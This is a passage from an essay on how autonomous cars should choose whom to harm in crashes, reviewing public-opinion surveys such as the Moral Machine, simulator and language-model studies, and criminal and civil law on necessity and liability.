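One can fairly reply that every planner has weights and that human drivers have never voted on theirs. The public can at least inspect and dispute explicit weights, but the company still needs a basis for choosing them. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer. The Munich team would prefer a social consensus among all road users but also calls user choice an important requirement. If Gogoll and Müller are right about the prisoner's dilemma, these two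 aims conflict, because users who are free to depart from the consensus have a reason to do so.

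## Can public opinion supply the rule?

If companies lack the authority to pick the weights and owners have a reason to pick selfish ones, an alternative is to ask the people who share the road. The Munich researchers hoped for a social consensus on the weights. Psychologists have collected answers since 2015, at first from a few hundred Americans at a time and later from millions of people worldwide.

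### Good for other people's cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys with nearly 2,000 American participants in total. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. Approval fell when participants imagined a relative in the car with them, but stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

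The same people did not want such a car for themselves. Participants who imagined riding with a relative rated how likely they were to buy each car on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises casualties. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. They gave the self-sacrificing algorithm a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars, and 33 as a choice for their own purchase. These respondents are in the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller illustrated with Ann and Ben.

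Gogoll and Müller proposed a law that binds everyone, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that people would not accept one. Participants gave the sacrifice a median moral rating of 70 out of 100, but their average support for enforcing it by law was below 50 in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

This gap led the three researchers to the worry that made the paper famous. If autonomous cars are much safer than human drivers, a law that puts buyers off also delays the gain in safety, and the delay may kill more people than the law saves. Rough figures show how this could happen. The invented rate of one crash dilemma per billion miles gave about 3,300 dilemmas a year in the United States. Suppose the law saves one extra life in each, which is generous, and that a full fleet of autonomous cars would halve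 the country's 39,254 annual road deaths. Delaying that fleet by one year would then lead to about 19,600 more deaths, and the law would take six years to save that many lives. With a tenth as many dilemmas it would take sixty years, and with ten times as many, about seven months.

The argument is weakest where it infers a delay in adoption from survey answers. Participants had just pictured a car killing them, a relative or their own child, which probably made the crash rule matter more to them than it would when shopping for a car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. They also asked about buying a car, whereas a robotaxi passenger only pays for a ride.

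### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers then joined a larger team that built the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a car with failed brakes and what would happen if it stayed on course or swerved. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

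The site served dilemmas in sets of 13. One was random, and the other twelve included two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, number of lives, and humans versus pets. The software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This variation let the team estimate the effect of each attribute separately. They measured each effect as the difference between the probability that visitors spared characters with the attribute and the probability that they spared characters with its opposite.

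For age the difference was 0.49, which means that visitors choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. The two other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), which reuses the human results for comparison, rounds the preference for humans to 0.6 and gives the preference for more lives as 0.6 or 0.7. It reports weaker preferences for people crossing legally (0.3 to 0.4), people of high status (0.3), fit people (0.2), and pedestrians over passengers (0.1).

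Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and visitors from it favoured the young and the high-status much less than others did. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories once under French rule. Visitors from it cared less about putting humans before pets and more about sparing women, the young and the fit. The clusters differ mostly in how strong these preferences are, rather than in their direction. Still, Spain falls in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, so even a rule for the European Union would have to cover countries from different clusters.

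Some national differences correlated with social conditions. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. These correlations don't establish causes, but they make it hard to treat a country's answers as its considered view of justice.

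The team acknowledged that its visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries, and that its scenarios treated every character's identity and death as certain, whereas a real car can only estimate them. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) add in *Goodness behind a wheel* that the site felt like a game, a complaint other critics share.

### A third answer

The most damaging criticism was that visitors who thought a car should ignore a victim's sex had no way to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. About half had to choose, for example, between programming cars to kill men and programming them to kill women. The others could also answer that cars should treat both equally. Among those forced to choose, 87.7 percent saved the women,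 but 97.9 percent of those offered the third answer chose it.

Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. On the other, whether to save many lives or few, people still preferred to save more. Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans to choose between a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and one whose decisions also depended on age, sex and status. Nearly 90 percent chose the first.

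In a reply published alongside the criticism, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, though "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the same policy. When Bigman and Gray used a less flattering description in a second survey, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On one of them, a small majority now preferred sparing people who obeyed the law.

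The team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after their 13 dilemmas, one for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 people. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting was equality for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. Each slider's starting position reflected the person's earlier choices, which may have biased answers towards those choices. But the bias cannot have been overwhelming, because visitors who had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas commonly moved the status slider to equality.

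An instruction to treat people equally does not tell a car where to steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer the word impartiality, which means only that personal traits must not affect the choice, so a further rule is needed to decide what the car does. They asked 102 people about choices between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each question also offered a specific impartial rule as a third answer. Participants chose it 76 percent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was to pick at random, and 61 percent when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

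The studies' findings match on sex and status but differ on age. The second column comes from Bigman and Gray's second survey, and the third from the study of impartial rules.

| Contest | Moral Machine effect | Chose equal treatment, 2019 | Chose an impartial rule, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.1 | 93% | 90% |
| High status over low | 0.3 | 85% | 74% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 61% | 41% |

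The last figure comes from a small sample, but it fits the slider data. Many people apparently do want cars to favour children, and say so even when they could answer otherwise.

Staying on course, the favourite rule, can also kill more people than necessary. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child, where swerving left would kill only the child and swerving right only the mother. A car that always stays on course kills both. To avoid this, the car has to rule out any path that kills more people than necessary before applying the impartial rule to what remains, a combination no participant voted on.

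### Behind a simulated wheel

Clicking on a diagram is very different from driving, so several groups have tested people's choices in virtual cars. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people steer between two lanes with different obstacles. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, no more than 12 participants hit the larger group. Participants also spared younger figures over older ones. Most mounted a pavement and hit one person there to save two or more in the road, so being on the pavement gave less protection than expected. In trials where the driver could go over a cliff instead, the choices best fitted a model in which people sacrifice themselves to save five or more.

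One participant complicated that last result. He drove into the group because he thought the car was going too slowly to kill anyone, whereas the cliff would certainly kill him, so by his own estimate he was minimising harm.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and finds the same general tendency to save more people. The driving studies disagree on self-sacrifice. In one with 60 participants, most people sacrificed themselves to reduce the harm, and in another with 15, nobody did. When an experiment gave 32 drivers two seconds to respond in poor visibility, the tendency to save more people no longer held, and more than a third of them hit five pedestrians even when the other path was empty. The eye-tracking data offer a better explanation for this than moral preference, since the drivers hardly looked to the sides.

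A simulator therefore records moral choices only if people have time to make them. Otherwise it records reflexes, and there is no good reason to copy those into software written months before a crash. Goodall's warning about training a car on drivers' behaviour also applies here.

### Language models take the test

Since 2023 researchers have put the same dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly because carmakers are looking into using such models in vehicles. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, tested four and found that their choices broadly matched human preferences but were less flexible. bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 showed effects above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their effect for sparing women over men was 0.4, compared with a slight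 0.1 among humans.

Exaggerating a majority preference is not always a mistake, because a fixed rule has to decide the same way every time. If four people in five would spare the human, the rule must spare the human always or never. Changes between versions of a model are more worrying. Two early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an effect of 0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. In a car, a routine update like this would shift the risk from pedestrians to passengers.

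Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations, the largest with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each, he calculated the distance between its nine effects and those of humans. A tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21 percent, and size explained about half the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering came even closer to the human results, especially among small models.

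Human averages are a flawed standard for judging models because they come from forced choices, and so include a preference of 0.3 for people of high status. A model that ignored status would score as less like humans, although most people say they want status ignored when they have that option. The prompts given to models usually also force a choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of how models explain their own behaviour, includes a case with four male victims on one path and four female victims on the other, and requires the whole answer to be "Case 1" or "Case 2". In early tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer such dilemmas. The refusals came from safety training, but they may be closer to what the public wants than the answers are.

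### From answers to a rule

The most literal way to turn public opinion into code is to let people vote in advance. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including members of the Moral Machine team, did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), using answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Their method gives each feature of an outcome a weight, fitted separately for each voter so that the weighted sums predict which outcome that voter prefers. It then averages the weights over all voters. A car in a dilemma uses the average weights to score each outcome and chooses the one with the highest score. The team proved that a range of standard voting rules would pick the same outcome, provided that the averaged model describes the electorate.

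That proviso matters because averaging voters' weights can overturn a majority. Suppose three voters must choose between sparing two elderly people and sparing one child. All three count each life as 1. Two of them add nothing for youth and would spare the pair, while the third adds 4 and would spare the child. The average bonus for youth is 1.33, so the child scores 2.33 against the pair's 2, and the car saves the child against the wishes of two of the three voters. In a model of this kind, a large weight mostly means that a voter chose very consistently, so the most consistent voters have more influence on the result.

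*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of behaviours, a network learns to predict which they prefer, and training rewards the system for behaviour that the network rates highly. Both techniques reproduce whatever preferences people express in their answers. An engineer can delete sex and status from the list of features before training, but somebody with authority has to make that decision, because the voters have not made it.

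Deliberation might produce better answers. Awad and colleagues hoped that their results would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. One form is the citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear experts and debate the question before making recommendations. Opinions on this subject seem easy enough to change for deliberation to make a difference, given how far a change of wording moved them. But that also means an assembly could drift towards the views of its most confident members. In one series of experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, participants became more willing to minimise harm when they saw others do so.

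Other scholars want to combine lay opinion with expert judgment. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane have proposed treating public attitudes as data, screening them for bias and then testing them against ethical theories. Cecchini and colleagues found some support for this approach when they asked 457 ethics scholars to judge ordinary driving scenes. The scholars tended to agree, even though they held different moral theories. However, the scenes were deliberately undramatic, such as a rude lane change, so the scholars might still disagree about whom a car should hit. Their judgments also depended most consistently on the driver's character, such as whether the driver was drunk or rushing someone to hospital, which is hard to apply to a car that has at best a driving style.

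In the third approach, a legislature writes the rule and uses surveys to learn where the public will resist it. The Moral Machine results are useful for this. Germany's ethics commission rejected any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues pointed out that a government that does the same must explain its decision to a public that strongly favours sparing children, and must expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

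### Does a preference have authority?

The British philosopher John Harris attacked the whole enterprise in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He objected above all to treating people's shared preferences as moral permission to program cars that way. A majority can want something unjust, and other people's survey answers don't amount to consent from those the rule would sacrifice.

Bigman and Gray illustrate the danger with a thought experiment. If the website had asked visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would have taken them as a reason to build racist cars. Yet the site did ask visitors to choose between rich and poor pedestrians. The public's answers can be odd as well as unfair. Goodall told Scientific American, for *Survey Polls the World*, that people recommend some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs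 over criminals".

Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine survey, wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". In a later reply, they treated the result on status as a warning. Visitors' choices suggested a hidden bias against poorer victims, and the team thought those same visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. Harris's criticism therefore applies more strongly to automatic voting schemes than to the survey itself.

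Awad and colleagues made a practical case for listening to the public. They argued that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, it would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed away from autonomous cars. This is partly true, and it may apply to any rule. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 people, in which participants preferred to leave crash decisions to human drivers.

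But the evidence that an unpopular crash rule would keep people out of the cars comes mostly from what people say they would do. Passengers already pay to ride in robotaxis whose cost functions they cannot inspect, which suggests that they care more about price and convenience than the survey answers imply, though one widely reported death could change that. Governments have also enforced unpopular safety rules. Bonnefon and colleagues mention laws that require children to be vaccinated before starting school, which some parents resist because they see a small risk to their own child for the benefit of others.

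Because a rule needs public acceptance, the public has something like a veto over it, but not the authority to write it. Public opposition can show a legislature that a rule will be hard to keep in force, but public support cannot make a prejudiced rule fair. The preference for saving more lives has the strongest claim to become a rule, because it is widely shared, has held up under most changes in research method and does not single out any group. Even so, its popularity does not settle whether the state may order a machine to kill one person so that several others live.

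## What does existing law say about harming one person to save another?

Courts ruled on people who had killed one person to save another long before autonomous vehicles existed. Their answers come mostly from criminal law and depend on the difference between justification and excuse. A justified act, such as killing an attacker in self-defence, is lawful because the circumstances remove the wrong. An excused act, such as a bank clerk handing over the bank's money at gunpoint, remains unlawful, but the court does not punish it because nobody could fairly blame the person who did it.

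Justification and excuse both lead to acquittal, but they give other people at the scene different rights. Others may help someone whose act is justified, and the person it harms may not fight back. Anyone may resist an act that is merely excused. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, repeats the legal scholar George Christie's conclusion that if turning the trolley towards one person were justified, that person's family could not lawfully stop it, and a bystander could hold them back by force.

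Kohler thought that the motorist in his 1915 example, who could only choose whom to hit, would go unpunished. In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a harder case. A goods wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and runs towards a station where a passenger train is standing. At the last minute a railway official switches the points and sends the wagon into the only siding, where it kills three workers, as he had foreseen. This case is harder because the official could have chosen not to act, and the workers were safe until he did. Welzel still thought he was not culpable, as Kirchmair reports.

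The German Criminal Code now deals with justification and excuse in separate sections. Section 34 justifies an act that averts a present danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Most German scholars hold that lives never outweigh other lives, whatever the numbers. The official would therefore be justified in sending the wagon into a flock of sheep, but not into three workers. Section 35 excuses people who break the law, even by killing, to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. The train passengers were strangers to the official, so it does not cover him. Many scholars would excuse him on an unwritten ground for people who sacrifice a few to save many, so that his act would be unlawful but he would go unpunished. No German court has clearly recognised this ground.

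### From the lifeboat to the operating theatre

The leading English case is R v Dudley and Stephens (1884). Tom Dudley, Edwin Stephens and two others were adrift in a small boat after their yacht sank. Close to starvation, Dudley and Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, for food. They had reason to think he was dying anyway. The court convicted both men of murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" The Crown then reduced the death sentences to six months in prison. The judges had ruled that the killing was not justified, but the Crown's mercy had roughly the effect of an excuse.

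English law kept this position until 2000, when the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie Attard. Gracie had a 94 percent chance of surviving the operation, which was certain to kill Rosie. Without it, doctors expected both to die within six months. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied explicitly on necessity, the defence that breaking a rule was the only way to avoid a greater harm. Necessity had to be a justification here, because the surgeons were not acting in a panic that could have excused them.

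Santoni de Sio, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, stresses how narrow that permission was. Rosie's body was the threat to her sister's life, Rosie would soon have died in any case, and judges had approved the operation beforehand after hearing from experts.

American law looks more open to counting lives. The Model Penal Code, a draft that many states have borrowed from, justifies conduct that avoids a greater harm than the one the broken law was meant to prevent, and its official commentary leaves this defence open even for intentional killing. But Santoni de Sio finds the idea unpopular among lawyers, and an older American case focused on duties rather than numbers. In 1842 a court tried a sailor named Holmes, who had helped throw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that a shipwreck does not cancel sailors' duties to their passengers, so any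 sailor not needed to handle the boat had no right to save himself at a passenger's expense. He added that the crew might have had a defence if they had drawn lots.

### Rules for a car from the law of necessity

Santoni de Sio draws tentative advice for programmers from this case law. A car should not systematically steer into people who would otherwise be safe. It may damage property to save people, and perhaps must. In 1974 an American court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The car may not hit a pedestrian or cyclist if it could hit another motor vehicle instead, however careless the pedestrian or cyclist has been. It also may not choose to hit a vehicle because that vehicle protects its occupants best, a rule that prevents the bias against well-protected road users that worried Patrick Lin. A manufacturer may not protect its customers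 by sacrificing other people's physical safety. A public authority, preferably an elected one, should make these rules, because industry custom and private contracts cannot authorise a killing.

Santoni de Sio does not rule out programmed killing entirely. In his example, six vehicles are about to go over the edge of a high bridge because one of them, carrying only a toddler, is out of control. An autonomous car could push that vehicle off and save the other five. The toddler's position is close to Rosie's, since the toddler's vehicle endangers everyone and the toddler will die anyway. He admits that no car could recognise such a situation any time soon.

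He is reluctant to go further partly because of incommensurability, the idea that some values have no common measure. Lives may have no objective value that can be added up, or they may have one that nobody has the time or information to calculate in an emergency. People may also have rights that it would be wrong to trade, whatever the result of the calculation. Better computers could help only with the lack of time and information. Even a perfect calculation for one crash would leave out the effects of a general policy, such as fear among the people it regularly puts at a disadvantage.

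The advice conflicts with itself in the example crash, where a car can brake and probably hit a pedestrian, swerve into an oncoming car, or steer into a wall. The preference for hitting vehicles over pedestrians favors swerving into the oncoming car, but the rule against drawing in outsiders forbids this, because that car's driver would be safe if the autonomous car did not swerve. Santoni de Sio thinks the duty to spare pedestrians is probably strict enough to require steering into the wall and killing the passenger. Yet he adds that manufacturers should not be allowed to program such sacrifices, because they also owe a duty to their customers. He proposes designing roads and vehicles so that the conflict hardly ever arises, which is sensible but doesn't settle which of the three paths the car should take when it does.

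### Why ten lives may count as one

In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, the criminal lawyer Coca-Vila (2017) accepts that software needs a definite answer every time. He bases that answer on the legal position of each person involved and rejects total harm as a guide.

He starts from an old principle of Roman law, that a misfortune stays with the person it falls on. Someone in danger may shift the harm to another person only within limits, which depend on how far that person is to blame for the danger. Someone fully to blame, such as an attacker, has to accept almost any defence. Someone partly to blame, for example through carelessness, has to accept the harm unless it is much greater than the harm it prevents. Someone who had nothing to do with the danger has to accept only a minor harm that prevents a far greater one. A freezing hiker may therefore tear down a stranger's hut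 to survive, but may not take the stranger's coat if the stranger would then freeze.

Coca-Vila also refuses to add one person's claim to another's, so each person's claim is just as strong when more people are standing on the other path. He borrows an example from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which nobody may leave a swimmer to drown in order to spare a thousand others a jellyfish sting. The example is persuasive about stings, but it does not establish his general view, because one can deny that any number of stings outweighs a death and still think two deaths are worse than one. Scanlon himself held that when lives are at stake on both sides, an additional life can break the tie.

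Coca-Vila tests his approach on five crashes. Santoni de Sio does not discuss them, so the last column gives what his advice seems to imply.

| Crash | Coca-Vila | Santoni de Sio's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail. The car can save its passenger only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian. | Stay on the road | Stay on the road |
| Ten young people run recklessly into the road. The car has swerved to avoid them and is now about to kill an elderly cyclist. | Steer back towards the ten | Unclear, since both options target someone it protects |
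| The passenger will survive only if the car enters an emergency braking lane, where two children are playing. | Enter the lane and kill the children | Stay out of the lane |
| Braking for a careless pedestrian would kill a motorcyclist who is following too closely. | Choose at random | Brake |
| The car will kill a motorcyclist without a helmet unless it changes lanes and slightly injures one with a helmet. | Change lanes | Stay in the lane |

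The case of the ten young people shows how far Coca-Vila's theory is from harm minimisation. The theory gives their ten lives the same weight as one, and the cyclist has the better claim because the young people's carelessness created the danger. If they had done nothing wrong, the outcome would have depended on who was in danger first.

Coca-Vila's argument about the braking lane is harder to defend. He says that such lanes exist to stop vehicles whose brakes have failed, so everyone should expect a car to turn into one, and anyone in the lane bears the risk. This follows from his premises, but small children cannot be expected to know what the lane is for, and it is hard to imagine a minister defending the rule after a car hit a child there.

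Coca-Vila recommends a lottery between the pedestrian and the motorcyclist, because both are somewhat at fault and neither has the better claim. A car, unlike a driver, has time to draw lots, and a random choice keeps out prejudice. He would give both sides equal odds even if there were two pedestrians. In the helmet case, his answer depends on how slight the injury is. If the rider with the helmet stood to break a bone, he would let the other rider die, because people who neglect their own protection can demand less from others. Many readers will find that too harsh a penalty for riding without a helmet.

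All five answers depend on knowing who would be in danger if nobody interfered. This is clear for a freezing hiker, but an autonomous car has no natural course, since an engineer has to program it to go straight just as much as to turn. On a bend, it isn't obvious whether going "straight" means following the road or leaving it. Coca-Vila recognizes part of this problem and replaces the natural course with what people would normally expect a vehicle to do at that place. Somebody then has to decide which expectations count, and no court has done so for autonomous vehicles.

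### Deciding months before the crash

These doctrines grew out of cases in which a judge reviewed what one person had done under terrible pressure. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) describes excusing necessity in criminal law as a form of understanding shown to people after the event. A programmer who writes the same manoeuvre into software is under no such pressure and is not saving a relative.

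The usual excuses are therefore unavailable. The only remaining defence is justification, which is unavailable under German law when lives are at stake on both sides. An engineer who programmed a car to do what Welzel's official did would have acted just as unlawfully as the official, but without his excuse. In theory, the engineer could face a manslaughter charge, because under German law a person who foresees a death as possible and accepts it can count as intending it.

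Even the wording of section 34 fits programmed crash decisions badly. It requires a present danger, and Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, accepts that this exists as soon as the car meets a deadly obstacle. But he points out that the conduct on trial is the programmer's, and nobody was in danger when the programmer wrote the code.

The same distance in time is also an argument for saving the greater number. Suppose a car can hit five people or one, and each of the six is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Each person's chance of dying in such a crash is five in six if cars always hit the five, but one in six if they always hit the one. Before the crash, all six therefore have reason to want cars to hit the one, including the person who will die. The three workers on Welzel's siding had no such reason, because their positions were already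 settled when the official acted. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin use this difference to argue that the car does not treat its victim as a mere tool, since the rule served that person's interests too.

This argument is a serious reply to the ban on adding up lives, although many German lawyers resist it, citing their constitutional court's 2006 ruling against shooting down hijacked airliners. It has the same weakness as the argument for a mandatory ethics setting, which is that people do not face equal odds. Someone who cycles to work alone is far more likely to be the one person sacrificed to save several than someone who takes the bus, so a rule of saving the greater number shifts risk from bus passengers to cyclists.

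Harming one person to save another can be lawful even when the decision is made calmly and in advance. The judges in the case of the twins made such a decision, and their permission covered a named child whom doctors had examined. A programmer has no such permission and no court to ask, since the victims are unknown and the crash may never happen. A legislature could permit a whole class of cases, if the constitution allows it. Santoni de Sio suggests binding guidelines for manufacturers, or even a public control centre that would direct autonomous traffic in an emergency. He also considers leaving the matter to judges applying existing law, but fears that without precedents their decisions would be arbitrary.

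### When the victim sues

Prosecutors may never charge an engineer over a crash rule, but a lawsuit for damages is much more likely. The usual claim is negligence, in which the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury.

A victim's own carelessness usually reduces the damages without removing them. In Goddard and Walker v Greenwood (2003), an English court held a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights 80 percent responsible for his injuries. The driver was still liable for the rest, because a green light does not relieve anyone of the need to keep a lookout. In Eagle v Chambers (2004), Lady Justice Hale put the larger share on a driver who had hit a pedestrian walking dangerously along a dual carriageway, and called cars "potentially dangerous weapons". The judges were apportioning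 damages after an accident, and did not decide that a driver may aim at the person who was more to blame. The 80 percent figure therefore does not justify an equivalent discount in the Munich planner, which gives less weight to the risk to people who cause the danger.

Under the sudden-emergency doctrine, a person who has to act at once in a danger they did not create need not show the judgment of someone with time to think. A New York court applied the doctrine generously in 1941 to a taxi driver who had jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed robber. The empty cab ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children, but the court found no negligence. A manufacturer will struggle to claim the same leeway, because the victim's lawyer will ask about the years the company had to prepare, even if the software had only half a second to react.

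Such a lawyer would probably sue over the product's design. In much of the United States, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at an acceptable cost, so judges and juries weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. In the worked crash, braking gives 0.50 expected deaths and hitting the wall gives 0.40. If the car brakes and kills the pedestrian, the pedestrian's family can argue that a planner that chose the wall would have been safer. If the car hits the wall and the passenger dies, the passenger's family can argue that the planner should have braked, but the company can answer that braking would have raised the expected deaths. As long as the jury counts everybody's risk, the company does best with a planner that minimises total harm.

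The civil test for a defective design adds up risks to different people, which Coca-Vila says the law must never do. A company could build the planner that is easiest to defend in a product liability case and find that criminal lawyers consider it unlawful. Even in the civil case, a low total risk is a weaker defence than it appears, because the jury sees one victim, usually injured or dead, whose lawyer can nearly always describe a design that would have spared the client.

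### Is a programmed swerve an intentional wrong?

In *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), Gurney uses "crash-optimization algorithm" to mean the method a car uses to determine whom or what to hit. Gurney expects society to want this algorithm to minimise harm regardless of fault. Stephen Wu, a Californian lawyer, asked in a 2020 article what legal consequences would follow if a manufacturer steered its car into a small group of people to save a larger group. If a court called that an intentional wrong rather than a design choice, the manufacturer could owe punitive damages, which can far exceed the victim's loss. Its insurer might also refuse to pay, since liability policies commonly exclude intentional injury.

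In American law, people intend a harm if they want it to happen or know that it is substantially certain to happen. The certainty must concern a particular victim or a small group in one place. Without this limit, every maker of kitchen knives would be committing battery. A large carmaker therefore does not intend the deaths it knows its cars will cause this year. For the same reason, a programmer who has never heard of the bystander would probably not have intended the harm.

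The bystander's lawyer could reasonably reply that an ordinary manufacturer merely foresees collisions, whereas this one wrote an instruction that works only by making the car drive into somebody. Santoni de Sio considers a similar defence for the programmer in his bridge example, that she never aimed at any individual. He thinks it might save her from a conviction for intentional murder but not for manslaughter.

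The answer is more convincing against a rule that names its victims, such as "hit the lone cyclist", than against a cost function that adds up small risks. Companies are therefore safer in court the less openly they state their moral choices, which is a bad incentive. A cautious company lawyer might well prefer a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret to a table that puts a price on a life. Companies could draw the same lesson from a notorious American case. In 1978 a Californian jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $3.5 million, after a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a crash. The jury had heard that Ford knew of inexpensive improvements and had not made them.

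### Will lawsuits do the work of ethics?

*Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) argues that most of the ethical debate is irrelevant. It cites the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed in 1897 that a bad man who cares nothing for ethical rules still wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. Casey expects profit-seeking companies to behave the same way and build cars that minimise liability. He finds this encouraging because citizens make the law, and they can arrange liability so that the right choice is also the cheapest one, even for a company that doesn't care about ethics.

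This is plausible as a prediction about companies. Mercedes backed away within days from its statement about putting occupants first. After an outcry in October 2016, the company said that its executive had been misquoted and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. But Mercedes was responding to press coverage rather than a court judgment, which suggests that concern for reputation influences companies faster than the courts do, at least when it comes to public statements.

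Companies learn slowly from lawsuits when the events are rare. Waymo's cars may never have faced a crash dilemma, so there may have been nothing to sue over. When an unusual crash does happen, the company may settle. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, as it was programmed to do. Cruise settled with her, so no court ruled on whether it was reasonable to program the car that way.

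Customers are an even weaker check, because they cannot inspect the cost function and have little reason to object if it favours them. The people it puts at risk are often pedestrians who bought nothing from the company.

A car that minimised liability would also make some choices that few people could accept. Lifelong care is expensive, so a court may award more to a person who is paralysed than to the family of a person who dies. Suppose a paralysis costs the company $10 million and a death costs $3 million, and the car must choose between a path that might paralyse someone and one that is equally likely to kill someone. The car would take the second path, as Holmes's bad man would. It would also hit people with low earnings rather than high earners, because damages partly replace lost income. Goodall warned of this bias in settlement data.

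A legislature could correct these prices, and Casey would presumably welcome that, but it would still face the moral question of which choices are right. Paying damages does not settle that question either. In Coca-Vila's helmet case, the car lawfully injures one rider to save another, and the injured rider can still claim compensation from the person who benefited. The payment makes a permitted choice fairer to the injured rider. In Dudley and Stephens, the killing would have been unlawful no matter how much money Richard Parker's family received.

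### The newest liability rules

William Widen, a law professor in Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want to simplify these lawsuits. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that courts treat the automated driving system as a driver with the same duty of care as a human. If the system drove in a way that a reasonable human driver would not have, it would be negligent and the manufacturer would pay. An injured pedestrian would need evidence of how the car behaved on the road, but would not need experts to find a flaw in millions of lines of code.

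Comparing the software with a careful human driver works well for the seconds before a crash. A court could ask whether a careful driver would have been going at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside the school in Santa Monica, and jurors know enough about driving to answer. The comparison helps much less with a choice between victims. A reasonable human would have reacted almost at random, and courts would have excused nearly any result under the sudden-emergency doctrine. The court would have to decide whether to excuse software in the same way, and if it didn't, it would have no human conduct to use as a standard.

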